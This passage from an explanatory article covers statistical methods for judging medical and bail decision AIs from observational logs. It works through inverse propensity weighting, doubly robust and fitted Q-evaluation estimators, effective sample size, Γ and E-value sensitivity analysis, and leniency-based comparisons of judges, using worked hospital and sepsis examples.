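In the example, each easy patient on whom the doctors and the AI agreed counts as 1.05 patients, and each such hard patient counts as 2.5. The 38 deaths among the easy patients become 38/0.95 = 40, and the 24 among the hard patients become 24/0.40 = 60. The total is 100 deaths per 1,000 patients, the same number that died under the doctors. This estimate is much better than concluding that patients do three times as well when doctors agree with the AI, but it is still wrong, because 112 patients would have died if the hospital had followed the AI.

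A common variant, called self-normalised or weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

AI's estimated value = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights

In the example the weights add up to 1,000, so the plain and self-normalised formulas give the same answer. With other propensities the weights may not add up to 1,000. Suppose the analyst used last year's records to estimate the propensity for hard patients and got 0.50. The 80 hard agreement patients would then stand for 160 patients instead of 200. The plain formula would still divide by 1,000 and give 88 deaths per 1,000, or 8.8%, as if the 40 missing patients had all survived. The self-normalised formula would divide by 960 and give 9.2%, which is closer to the 10.0% that the correct propensity gives.

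Self-normalising also keeps the estimate between the best and worst outcomes in the data. The plain formula can give impossible answers: if a patient with a propensity of 0.0005 dies, her weight of 2,000 puts the estimated mortality in a log of 1,000 patients above 200%. However, the self-normalised estimate is slightly biased in small samples. Only the plain formula is unbiased, and only if the propensities are right. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) incorrectly describes the self-normalised estimate as unbiased.

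### Predicting the outcomes instead

The outcome-model method, also known as the direct method, does without propensities. The analyst fits a model that predicts the outcome from the patient's features and treatment, asks it what would happen to each patient with the AI's treatment, and takes the average:

AI's estimated value = sum of (predicted outcome with the AI's action) over all cases / number of cases

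With only two grades of patient, the model can use the log's death rates for patients who received the AI's treatment, which were 5% for easy patients and 30% for hard ones. It predicts 40 deaths among the 800 easy patients and 60 among the 200 hard ones, so the total is again 100.

Estimates from an outcome model vary less from sample to sample than estimates from weighting. But the model has to predict well for the kinds of patients who rarely received the treatment the AI recommended, and it has the fewest examples of these to learn from. When such examples are scarce, weighting produces huge weights that reveal the problem, whereas an outcome model extrapolates, and the result looks like any other prediction.

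The doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts from the outcome model's predictions and corrects them using the errors the model made in the agreement cases:

AI's estimated value = average predicted outcome with the AI's action + sum of ((actual outcome − predicted outcome) / propensity) over the agreement cases / number of cases

Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 20% of hard patients would die after surgery, the AI's choice for all of them. It then predicts 80 deaths in total, 40 easy and 40 hard. Among the 80 hard patients who did have surgery it expected 16 deaths, but 24 died. Dividing the 8 extra deaths by 0.40 gives 20, and 80 + 20 brings the estimate back to 100. If instead the model is right and the propensity is wrong, there is no error to correct, so the wrong weight does no harm. The estimator fails if both are wrong:

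| Predicted mortality of hard patients after surgery | Propensity used for them | Estimated deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (as in the log) | 0.40 (as in the log) | 100 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 100 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 90 |

Double robustness gives less protection than its name suggests. It gives the analyst two chances to describe the recorded data correctly, but it can't make up for something that nobody recorded. In the first row both models are exactly right: doctors operate on 40% of the patients recorded as hard, and 30% of those patients die, as the models predict. The estimate is still 12 deaths too low. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, makes the same point about even the most sophisticated versions of the method.

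### Which assumption failed

All of these methods assume ignorability and overlap. Ignorability means that no unrecorded factor affects both the human's decision and the outcome. Overlap means that, in every kind of case, humans sometimes take the AI's recommended action.

The example has plenty of overlap on the recorded features, since the doctors operated on 40% of even the hard patients. But ignorability failed because the record didn't mention frailty. As a result, the weighting used the 80 sturdier patients to represent the 120 frail ones.

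If the hospital recorded frailty and ran the analysis again, the confounding would disappear, but there would be no overlap for frail patients. The doctors operated on none of the 120 frail patients, so their propensity for surgery is zero, no agreement case can represent them, and the log contains no information about how they would fare after surgery. The plain formula would add 40 deaths among the easy patients to 24 among the sturdy ones and give a mortality of 6.4%, as if every frail patient had survived. The only warning would be that the weights add up to 880 instead of 1,000. Self-normalising would remove that warning and give 7.3%.

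Now suppose the doctors had operated on 10 of the 120 frail patients, for reasons unrelated to their chances, and 4 of them had died. Each of the 10 would stand for 12 patients, so the 4 deaths would count as 48, and the total would be 40 + 24 + 48 = 112, which is correct. But one death more or fewer among those 10 patients would move the estimate by 12 deaths per 1,000, about the whole gap between the AI and the doctors. Better records can help by removing a hidden bias and making it clear that there is too little data, but they may not show whether the AI does better.

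### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision as the weighted ones. The usual formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, is:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the original example, 760 patients have a weight of 1/0.95 and 80 have a weight of 1/0.40. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,342, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/1,342, or about 745. The log of 1,000 patients contains 840 agreement cases, and the uneven weights reduce the effective sample size by about 95 more. In the version with 10 operations on frail patients, the effective sample size drops to about 423.

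The figure of 745 makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because most of those patients are easy cases on which the AI and the doctors hardly differ. The comparison depends mainly on the hard patients, and the evidence about surgery for them comes from 80 operations. Sampling error alone makes the estimated difference between the AI and the doctors uncertain by about 16 deaths per 1,000 in either direction, so this hospital could not have detected a true difference of 12 even with perfect records. An analyst should therefore calculate the effective sample size separately for the kinds of case in which disagreement is common.

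A large effective sample size also doesn't show that an estimate is unbiased. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, the estimate would still be a tie, but its margin of error would shrink to about 1.6 deaths per 1,000, and the hospital would confidently rule out the true answer.

### Decisions in sequence

Many advisors make recommendations over and over for the same patient. The outcome then depends on the whole series of actions, and the weight of a patient's history is the product of the weights at each step:

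weight of a history = (weight at step 1) × (weight at step 2) × … × (weight at the last step)

When an AI gives one definite recommendation per step, a single disagreement sets the whole product to zero. Suppose the AI advises on a patient every hour for five days, and the doctors have a 90% chance of agreeing with each of its 120 recommendations, independently of the others. The chance that they agree throughout is 0.9^120, or about 3 in a million. A log of a million patients would contain about three usable histories, each with a weight of roughly 310,000. Even at 99% agreement per step, only 30% of the histories would be usable.

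In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this on the records of 19,275 people with sepsis in intensive care. Every four hours a learned policy chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers split the patients at random 50 times, each time training the policy on 80% of them and testing it on the other 3,855.

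On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero. Gottesman and colleagues call this number the effective sample size. Kish's formula would give a lower number if the weights among the 25 were uneven. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) summarises the result as "only a few dozen" patients.

The policy wasn't especially unusual. The researchers also tried one that always chose the doctors' most common action for patients in the same state. A policy with definite recommendations can't get closer to the doctors than that, yet this one kept only 167 patients.

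The 25 patients who remained also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for the whole group, because shorter histories offer fewer chances to disagree. The same selection made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors look better than every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only histories that matched it were those of patients who had received neither treatment, mostly because they were not very ill.

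Gottesman and colleagues suggest restricting the AI to treatments that doctors already use, or letting it recommend several options with different probabilities so that more patient histories keep some weight. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) takes the second approach by "softening" the policy, so that at each step it follows the AI's choice most of the time and otherwise imitates the doctors. This makes more of the data usable, but the estimate then describes a mixture of the AI and the doctors, not the AI alone. In general, estimates are most precise for an AI that nearly always agrees with the doctors, which is when choosing between them matters least.

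### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying weights by extending the outcome model to sequences. The analyst works backwards from the last decision. A model first learns to predict the final outcome from the patient's state and the last treatment. For the decision before that, the model learns to predict the outcome on the assumption that the AI chooses the last treatment, and so on back to the start:

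value of an action now = any immediate outcome + predicted value of the AI's action at the next step

The estimate is the average predicted value of the AI's first action. It uses every patient's history, including those in which treatment departed from the AI's advice. The model behind it must be able to represent the true values, and it has to extrapolate, often several steps in a row, for combinations of state and treatment that rarely occur in the log.

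Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, applied this reweighting to 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry. The AI chose among six drug strategies at two points, soon after admission and at discharge. Even with only two decisions, the weighting failed because the AI sometimes chose treatments that the doctors almost never gave. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, and the largest weight was close to a quadrillion.

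Fitted Q-evaluation gave a more favorable estimate, with the policy 0.0069 ahead of the doctors (p = 0.048) on a scale where one point of the standard seven-level disability score is worth 0.167. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the advantage to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted the part of each patient's disability score and penalty that a model could predict from features recorded before treatment, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291).

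Subtracting a forecast made before treatment is a useful check. Any two policies start with the same patients, so the subtraction doesn't change the true difference between them. If the estimated difference changes a lot, some of the estimated treatment effect probably reflects how sick the patients already were. The evidence here is only suggestive, because the policy trained on the adjusted outcome was itself somewhat different. Rhee works for a medical AI company, which makes a negative result about a medical AI a little more credible.

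The registry also shows why an AI's policy should not be evaluated using the values its own training algorithm assigns to it. Those values were 5 to 131 times as large as the ones from fitted Q-evaluation.

### Checking an estimate

Before looking at the result, an analyst should check the effective sample size, the heaviest case's share of the total weight, and the number of cases with nonzero weight. Rhee's checklist requires an effective sample size of at least 10% of the log. This is only a rule of thumb, because 10% of a million cases is 100,000, which is plenty, but 10% of 200 is only 20, which is too few.

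*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) publishes these figures for a recent system. A language model proposes doses for patients with sepsis, and a separate scoring model picks one of the proposals. The test covered 500 patients, with scores that run from −1 for death to 1 for survival:

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Fitted Q-evaluation | Effective sample size |
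|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Imitation of the doctors | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.5 |
| Language model with scoring model | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Scoring model alone | 1.136 | 0.617 | 2.7 |

A single patient carries two thirds of the weight behind the third row, where the AI appears to clearly beat the doctors. The row's 95% interval, from 0.762 to 0.968, excludes the doctors' score, but it is narrow partly because the researchers kept the fitted models fixed while they resampled the patients. The interval therefore leaves out any uncertainty about the models.

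The other rows give more reason for doubt. A policy trained to copy the doctors should score about as well as they do, yet the doubly robust estimate implies that most of its patients would die. The score of 1.136 is impossible on this scale. The paper acknowledges the low effective sample sizes and calls for prospective evaluation before any clinical use.

An imitation policy is a good test because the analyst knows roughly what the answer should be. The doctors' own estimated policy can't serve as a test, because every weight is then 1 and the estimator returns the average outcome in the log. Obviously bad policies are useful too. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, included several, such as random doses and constant maximum doses, in 17,550 evaluations on sepsis records. With one way of scoring outcomes, where higher is better, the doctors averaged −4.39, and weighted importance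 sampling gave random dosing −3.84. The doubly robust estimates put all ten policies between −1.55 and −0.14, so even constant maximum doses appeared far better than the doctors. If an evaluation ranks random treatment above experienced clinicians, there is little reason to trust its estimate for the AI.

Analysts also need to check that the propensity model is well calibrated. For example, when it gives an action a 20% chance, the doctors should take that action about 20% of the time. Errors matter most when propensities are small. Mistaking 0.02 for 0.01 doubles a weight from 50 to 100, while mistaking 0.52 for 0.51 hardly changes it. Luo and colleagues found that their model's errors were largest where its probabilities were small. When they applied a standard method of recalibration, more of the probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 and the largest weights grew even larger. They conclude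 that analysts should use calibration with caution. However, if the true propensities are tiny, a model that overstates them makes the lack of overlap harder to see without fixing it.

It also helps to report several estimators side by side, as *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) does with four. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and the weights or the model's errors may show which. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimators can share a false assumption. In the hospital example, inverse propensity weighting, its self-normalised form, the outcome model and the doubly robust estimator all gave exactly 100 deaths, and all were wrong for the same reason. Zhao treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic that doesn't replace examining the assumptions they share.

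### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can't tell from an ordinary log whether an estimate was right, so they usually test these methods on simulated or partly simulated data, according to *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026). Voloshin (2019) presented the first comprehensive benchmark of this kind in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*.

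Recent tests confirm the trouble with long sequences. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compared estimates with the true values of policies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. Weighted importance sampling and the doubly robust method both had large and unstable errors, while two methods based on neural networks came much closer. The paper introduced one of those two methods, and its tests may favor that method, since researchers seldom present a new method with a test on which it loses. But the poor results of the older methods are what we would expect from multiplying weights over a long sequence.

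*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows that a simulator built from medical records also has a gap. ICU-Sepsis, a widely used benchmark, turns intensive-care records into 713 patient states with 25 possible treatments in each. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations occurred more than 20 times in the records. For the rest, the benchmark's designers had to make up what happens next. By default, a rare treatment has the average effect of the common ones in the same state, but users can set rare treatments to result in death instead.

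The choice of rule can decide the result. A policy that picks treatments at random has an estimated survival rate of 78% under the default rule, about the same as the doctors. Its estimate falls below 1% under the alternative, and the doctors' estimate falls to 42% because they also sometimes give rare treatments. Alif and colleagues propose reporting both figures as the ends of a range, like the bounds for a shadow-mode log. The lower end needs no assumption, and the upper end assumes only that rare treatments are no better than the usual ones.

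Among comparisons where at least one policy sometimes used a rare treatment, the assumption about rare treatments raised the share that the ranges settled from 6.6% to 46.3%. On a sepsis simulator whose workings the researchers knew, none of the 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong. When they had to estimate those workings from a limited number of simulated patients, as a hospital would with real ones, about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong.

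Comparing two policies can be easier than measuring either one. Online companies usually compare algorithms with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one or the other. Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, accept that individual estimates from logs are much less accurate than those from A/B tests, but show that they can sometimes pick the better algorithm more reliably, because both estimates come from the same data and some of their errors cancel. A hospital comparing an AI with its doctors can't count on this cancellation to remove bias from confounding, because it reads the doctors' mortality directly from the log and the bias affects only the AI's estimate.

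Tests of hidden confounding are harder to find. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) reports that no collection of deliberately confounded datasets existed, so it builds its own. It takes real data in which the outcome is known, treats that outcome as what would happen without treatment, and simulates a decision maker who can partly predict it. The data given to the analyst leave out what the decision maker knew about the outcome.

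*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) varied the strength of such a hidden factor in simulated data and used the standard methods to choose a treatment policy. Inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust method did well only when the hidden confounding was absent or very weak.

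## Allowing for difficulty that the record does not show

The reweighted estimate for the invented hospital missed 12 deaths per thousand patients because nobody had recorded which patients were frail. An analyst can't adjust for facts that aren't in the log, but can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much they would have to matter to change the conclusion. If several people make the same kind of decision, the analyst can also compare how strict and lenient decision makers handled similar cases, which adds new evidence about the missing outcomes.

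### Capping what the record can hide

The marginal sensitivity model, which comes from the statistician Zhiqiang Tan, sums up the unrecorded facts in one number. For cases with the same recorded features, the log gives the odds of agreement, meaning the probability that the human agrees with the AI divided by the probability that the human doesn't. The true odds for a particular patient may differ, because the doctor may have noticed something that also affects how the patient would fare with the AI's treatment. The model assumes that they differ by at most a factor of Γ (the Greek letter gamma):

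1/Γ ≤ true odds of agreement / odds of agreement according to the record ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, ignorability holds and the usual reweighted estimate is right. If Γ has no limit, we are back to the bounds without assumptions. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turn the cap on the odds into a range for the weight of each agreement case:

lowest weight = 1 + (recorded weight − 1) / Γ

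highest weight = 1 + Γ × (recorded weight − 1)

In the running example, the doctors agreed with the AI on 40% of the hard patients, which gives odds of 2/3 and a weight of 2.5. With Γ = 2, the true odds can be anywhere from 1/3 to 4/3, and the weight from 4 down to 1.75. To find the highest mortality the AI could have had, the analyst gives the largest weight to the patients who died. The survivors get what is left, because the weights must add up to 200 hard patients. To find the lowest mortality, the analyst gives the smallest weight to the patients who died.

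| Hard patients after agreement | Cases | Weight for highest mortality | Patients represented | Weight for lowest mortality | Patients represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 24 | 4.00 | 96 | 1.75 | 42 |
| Survived | 56 | 1.86 | 104 | 2.82 | 158 |

The same calculation gives between 39 and 42 deaths among the easy patients. That range is narrow because the doctors made the same choice as the AI for nearly all of them. In total, between 81 and 138 patients per thousand would have died under the AI's choices, so its mortality is between 8.1% and 13.8%. This range includes both the AI's true mortality of 11.2% and the doctors' 10.0%.

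The requirement about totals matters more as Γ grows. With Γ = 5, the highest weight for a hard patient is 8.5, so the 24 deaths could stand for 204 deaths among 200 patients. Requiring the weights to add up to 200 lowers this to 127. Kallus and Zhou impose the requirement separately for each treatment. The example imposes it for each grade of difficulty, which is stricter.

| Γ | Range for the AI's mortality |
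|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 1.33 | 9.1% to 11.3% |
| 2 | 8.1% to 13.8% |
| 5 | 7.0% to 17.5% |
| No limit | 6.2% to 22.2% |

The range includes the true value once Γ reaches only about 1.33. With the AI's treatment, 72 of the 200 hard patients would have died, and the doctors chose that treatment for 24 of them. So the odds of agreement for these 72 patients were 24 to 48, or 1/2, rather than the 2/3 estimated from the record. This modest difference was enough to leave 12 deaths per thousand out of the estimate.

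The adjusted estimate in the example was an exact tie, so even a tiny amount of hidden confounding could favour either side. Sensitivity analysis is more informative when the estimate shows a difference. Suppose 56 of the 120 hard patients in the disagreement cases, rather than 36, had died with the doctors' treatment. The doctors' mortality would be 12.0%, while the AI's estimated mortality would still be 10.0%, an apparent 20 fewer deaths per thousand patients. The top of the AI's range reaches 12.0% at a Γ of about 1.53. Anyone who believes the true Γ is smaller than that can conclude that the AI was better, ignoring sampling error, which these ranges leave out.

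### Choosing a value for Γ

Γ can't be estimated from the log, so the analyst has to argue for a value. It helps to restate Γ as a range of death rates, because few surgeons have a view on odds ratios. In the example, 30% of the hard patients who received the AI's treatment died. A Γ of 2 means that anywhere from 15% to 60% of the other hard patients might have died if they had received it too. A surgeon may have a view on whether 60% is believable for patients the hospital chose not to operate on.

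The analyst can also compare the unrecorded facts with recorded ones, an approach Kallus and Zhou take from earlier work on calibration. The analyst leaves out a recorded variable, such as age, and measures how far the odds of agreement move, then asks whether the doctors could have used something unrecorded that mattered as much as age.

For the hospital, the obvious variable to leave out is the grade of difficulty. The odds of agreement are 840 to 160, or 5.25, across all patients, and 0.67 for hard patients, which is lower by a factor of 7.9. If the doctors knew something else as important as the grade, the AI's mortality could be anywhere from 6.7% to 18.7%, which is nearly as wide as the range without assumptions. It is plausible that the hospital has already recorded the most important facts if the record contains everything the doctors looked at before deciding, but much less plausible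 if they decided at the bedside.

This calibration can also be too pessimistic. In the example, frailty completely determined the doctors' choice, and they operated on none of the frail patients, so by this measure Γ would have to be infinite. But a Γ of 1.33 was enough, because frailty predicted death only moderately. With surgery, 40% of the frail patients would have died, compared with 30% of the sturdy ones. How strongly a hidden fact influences the decision sets an upper limit on the Γ an analyst needs, but the Γ actually needed also depends on how strongly the fact predicts the outcome. A hospital could learn something about both by asking nurses to grade frailty for a random sample of patients and checking how much the estimate changes.

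Using Γ alone also allows the worst case to hold for every patient at once. That may be too pessimistic if doctors rely on unrecorded facts only in exceptional cases. Kallus and Zhou therefore offer a version with a budget, which also limits how far the weights can move on average. This narrows the range, but the analyst then has to justify the budget as well as Γ.

### The E-value

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) defines the E-value as the smallest association that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome, after accounting for the recorded features, to explain away a result. The association is expressed as a risk ratio, where 2 means that something is twice as common in one group as in the other.

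Suppose a factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most D and is at most T times as common in one treatment group as in the other. The most it can distort an observed risk ratio is a factor of:

B = D × T / (D + T − 1)

Setting D and T equal and asking when B matches the whole observed risk ratio (RR) gives the formula:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst first takes its reciprocal. VanderWeele and Ding illustrate the method with a study that had not adjusted for smoking. In that study, infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as infants fed only breast milk. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by 4 and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6 and the ratio would fall only to about 2.4. The E-value is 7.2, so only a very strong factor could account for the whole association.

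In the version of the hospital example where the AI appears to save 20 lives per thousand, 46.7% of the hard patients given drugs died, compared with 30% of those who had surgery. The risk ratio is 1.56, which gives an E-value of about 2.5. This means that a hidden factor could explain the difference if it were 2.5 times as common among the patients given drugs and multiplied the risk of death by 2.5. The analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. Here the 95% interval starts at 1.06, which gives an E-value of only 1.3, so a weak hidden factor would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

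Many regression models report an odds ratio instead of a risk ratio. The two are close when the outcome is rare, but not when it is common. If more than about 15% of people have the outcome, VanderWeele and Ding recommend taking the square root first:

RR ≈ √(odds ratio)

The odds ratio for the hard patients is 2.04. Its square root, 1.43, gives an E-value of 2.2, reasonably close to the 2.5 calculated from the actual risks. Putting 2.04 straight into the formula would give 3.5 and make the finding look much more robust than it is.

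A high E-value doesn't show that a finding is causal. In the original log, patients died 3.2 times as often when their doctors disagreed with the AI, so the vendor could report an E-value of 5.9, even though difficulty alone explains the whole gap. Hard patients were six times as likely to die as easy ones and nearly eight times as common among the disagreement cases. Confounders that strong are unusual in studies of diet or breastfeeding but expected in a log of medical decisions, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill people are.

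A low E-value, such as the 1.46 discussed below for advice in intensive care, means that a fairly weak unrecorded factor could be enough to explain away the result, though it doesn't show that such a factor exists. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* cautions that the bounds behind the formula are guaranteed to be exact only in a certain region. Outside that region, the E-value may make a result look more fragile than it is.

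E-values and Γ are also on different scales. The apparent saving of 20 lives has an E-value of about 2.5 but disappears at a Γ of 1.53. Γ measures how closely the doctors' choice followed the patients' prospects themselves, while the E-value describes a factor less closely linked to both the choice and the prospects.

### Outcomes that the treatment cannot have changed

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect must be zero. If the analyst finds an effect anyway, something is wrong with the method or the data. The coin-flip alerts that Nemati and colleagues simulated were a negative control.

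The hospital could run a similar test on an outcome that came before the decision. Treatment given in May can't change how many days a patient spent in hospital the previous winter. The analyst would apply the same adjustment for difficulty, then compare those earlier stays between hard patients who had surgery and those who received drugs. If the drug group had spent twice as long in hospital, the two groups differed before treatment, and the death rate after surgery would be a poor guide to how the drug group would have fared with surgery.

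The control has to depend on the same hidden facts as the real outcome. Earlier hospital stays would probably reveal differences in frailty, but not a doctor's impression that a patient had deteriorated overnight. A passed test is therefore only mildly reassuring, although a failed one is strong evidence of a problem. After a failure, also adjusting for the control helps, but it removes only the part of the difference that the control measures.

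### From ranges to a choice between policies

A hospital choosing between decision rules needs the range of the difference in harm between them. Kallus and Zhou use regret, the harm under a proposed policy minus the harm under a baseline. For the hospital at Γ = 2, the regret of following the AI instead of the doctors ranges from 19 fewer deaths per thousand to 38 more.

They mainly use this to design policies. From a set of candidates, their method picks the policy with the smallest regret relative to the baseline in the worst case that Γ allows. The baseline has zero regret against itself, so if it is among the candidates, the chosen policy's worst-case regret can't be above zero. Apart from sampling error, the chosen policy then does no worse than the baseline, as long as Γ was set high enough. If the evidence is too weak to show that another candidate would beat the baseline even in the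 worst case, the method keeps the baseline.

Kallus and Zhou tested this on hormone therapy for women after the menopause. In an observational study, women who took it had 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers stopped the hormone treatment early because heart disease had risen dangerously. Using partly simulated data built from the two studies, Kallus and Zhou trained policies on the observational part and checked them against the randomised part. Policies trained in the usual way did harm, while their cautious method could improve on the baseline. In a shadow-mode trial, however, the guarantee doesn't cover a comparison with doctors who also use what they see at the bedside, because the baseline must be a fixed rule that uses recorded features, such as "treat nobody". That comparison has to use the doctors' actual results from the log, as the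 hospital example does.

Jung and colleagues replace the hard cap with probabilities. Their model gives each defendant in a bail case an unknown number that stands for everything the judge saw but nobody recorded. This number can affect the judge's decision, the defendant's chance of missing court if released, and that chance if bail is set. The analyst chooses a prior, which is a loose guess about how strong these effects are, and the model combines it with the data to produce a range of likely results for each policy.

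In their data, judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13% of all defendants missed court. The ranges were wider for policies that released many more or many fewer people, because the log contains less evidence about decisions far from current practice. The usual estimate understated how many people would miss court if nearly everyone were released, as we would expect if judges had identified people who were riskier than their records suggested. Even after this allowance, some algorithmic policies would have released more people than the judges did and had fewer of them miss court.

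To check the method, Jung and colleagues simulated outcomes from the real cases, so they knew the true results, and then hid most of the recorded features. Their ranges contained the true results whether the analyst could see only age, age and gender, or age, gender and earlier missed hearings. An older method, which assumed that a hidden factor could double or triple the odds, often missed them. This is encouraging, but the simulated data came from models similar to the one being tested. With real data, analysts can't tell from the log whether there are strong hidden effects, so much of the precision comes from the prior and the assumed shape of the model. A court that uses this method should check that its conclusion holds under a range of priors.

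As before, calculating bounds directly for the difference gives a narrower range. Guerdan and colleagues show that this holds whether the range comes from the marginal sensitivity model or from differences between decision makers. If overall accuracy is the measure, the range shrinks by at least twice the uncertainty about the cases that neither policy selects.

They applied this to about 48,000 synthetic records, modelled on real data, of decisions about enrolling patients in a programme for people at high risk of illness. Doctors had made the decisions with help from a risk score, and the alternative was to use the score alone. The measure was the share of patients left out of the programme who didn't need it. With a separate range for each policy, the results were conclusive only for patients aged 65 and over. With a direct range for the difference, the score alone did worse in every group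 except White patients under 65. In small samples, however, the separate ranges contained the true answer more often, because they are wider and leave more room for estimation errors.

Guerdan and colleagues used the marginal sensitivity model because their data didn't show which doctor decided each case. With that information, they could have looked for evidence about the missing outcomes instead of putting a limit on them.

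### Learning from lenient judges

Judges differ in leniency just as the loan officers did, so a lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would jail, and the records show how they behave after release. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, the two judges see the same mix of defendants, including in traits that nobody records. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in leniency to compare an algorithm with New York City judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018).

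The method, called contraction, takes the people whom lenient judges released and lets the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until it has jailed as many people as the strict judges did. Everyone the algorithm considers was released in reality, so the log contains every outcome it needs. An invented example shows the steps:

| | Strict judges | Lenient judges | Lenient judges, then the algorithm |
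|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Released | 700 | 800 | 700 |
| Missed court | 95 | 120 | 75 |

The strict judges jailed 100 more people than the lenient ones and prevented 25 missed hearings. The algorithm would also jail 100 more, but 45 of those people missed court after being released, so it would prevent 45 missed hearings. Picking 100 of the released defendants at random would have prevented about 15. On these figures, the strict judges can tell who is risky, but the algorithm is better at it.

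Kleinberg and colleagues divided the New York judges into fifths by leniency. Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than judges in the most lenient fifth, and crime, which here means missing court, was 9.9% lower. Using contraction, the researchers estimated that the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more. If it had jailed 6.6 points more, crime would have been 20.1% lower.

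The study is better known for larger figures from a simulation of all the city's cases, in which the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These results are less reliable than the contraction results because the algorithm would also release people whom the judges had jailed. The researchers had to predict how those people would behave from the records of similar people who were released, but the judges may have seen signs of risk in the courtroom that the records don't show.

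### What has to be true

The comparison depends on cases being assigned to judges almost at random. It fails if a court sends its most serious cases to its strictest judges. Analysts can compare judges who worked in the same courthouse at the same time, and check whether their defendants had similar ages, charges and criminal records. Large differences in these recorded features would make unrecorded differences likely too.

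Random assignment is enough to show that lenient judges followed by an algorithm do better than strict judges, but not that the algorithm would do better alone. The lenient judges in the example had already jailed 200 people, perhaps after seeing something alarming in court, and the algorithm benefits from that screening. If lenient judges are especially good at noticing such things, contraction attributes their skill to the algorithm. Analysts therefore usually assume that lenient and strict judges are equally skilled and differ only in how much risk they accept.

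They also assume monotonicity, which means that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would, and some others. The strict judges and the algorithm are then choosing whom else to jail from the same 800 people, so it is fair to compare 25 prevented missed hearings with 45. The assumption can fail, because one judge may be lenient about drugs and harsh about domestic violence, while another is the reverse. Comparing judges separately for each type of charge makes the assumption more believable, but leaves fewer cases in each comparison.

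Even if all of this holds, contraction can show only whether an algorithm is better at choosing whom else to jail, not whether it could safely release people whom even the most lenient judges jailed. It also measures judges by a single outcome. A judge might knowingly accept a higher risk of a missed hearing to keep a parent at home, and that choice would count as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this objection and found that the gains extended to violent crime and could come with smaller racial disparities. That partly answers it, but a judge may have many other reasons for a decision.

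Other studies of bail also find weaknesses in how judges predict risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. An average over all the judges would obscure the other 10%, whose overrides a court would want to keep. In Dane County the algorithm did worse than the judge, so the New York results can't be used to predict how a different algorithm would do in a different court.

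### Narrower ranges from several decision makers

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out what this kind of variation can establish with and without strong assumptions. They treat the assigned judge as an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome.

In the example, the strict judges' records alone show that between 95 and 395 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if everyone were released, since any number of the 300 people they jailed might do so. The lenient judges' records give a range of 120 to 320. Both groups of judges see the same mix of defendants, so the narrower range applies to both. Between 25 and 225 of the 300 people jailed by the strict judges would therefore have missed court, instead of anywhere from none to all of them. This calculation requires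 no assumption about monotonicity or skill.

Chen and colleagues also show when the data give an exact answer. With two groups of judges, the formula is:

estimated risk = difference in missed hearings / difference in releases = (120 − 95) / (800 − 700) = 25%

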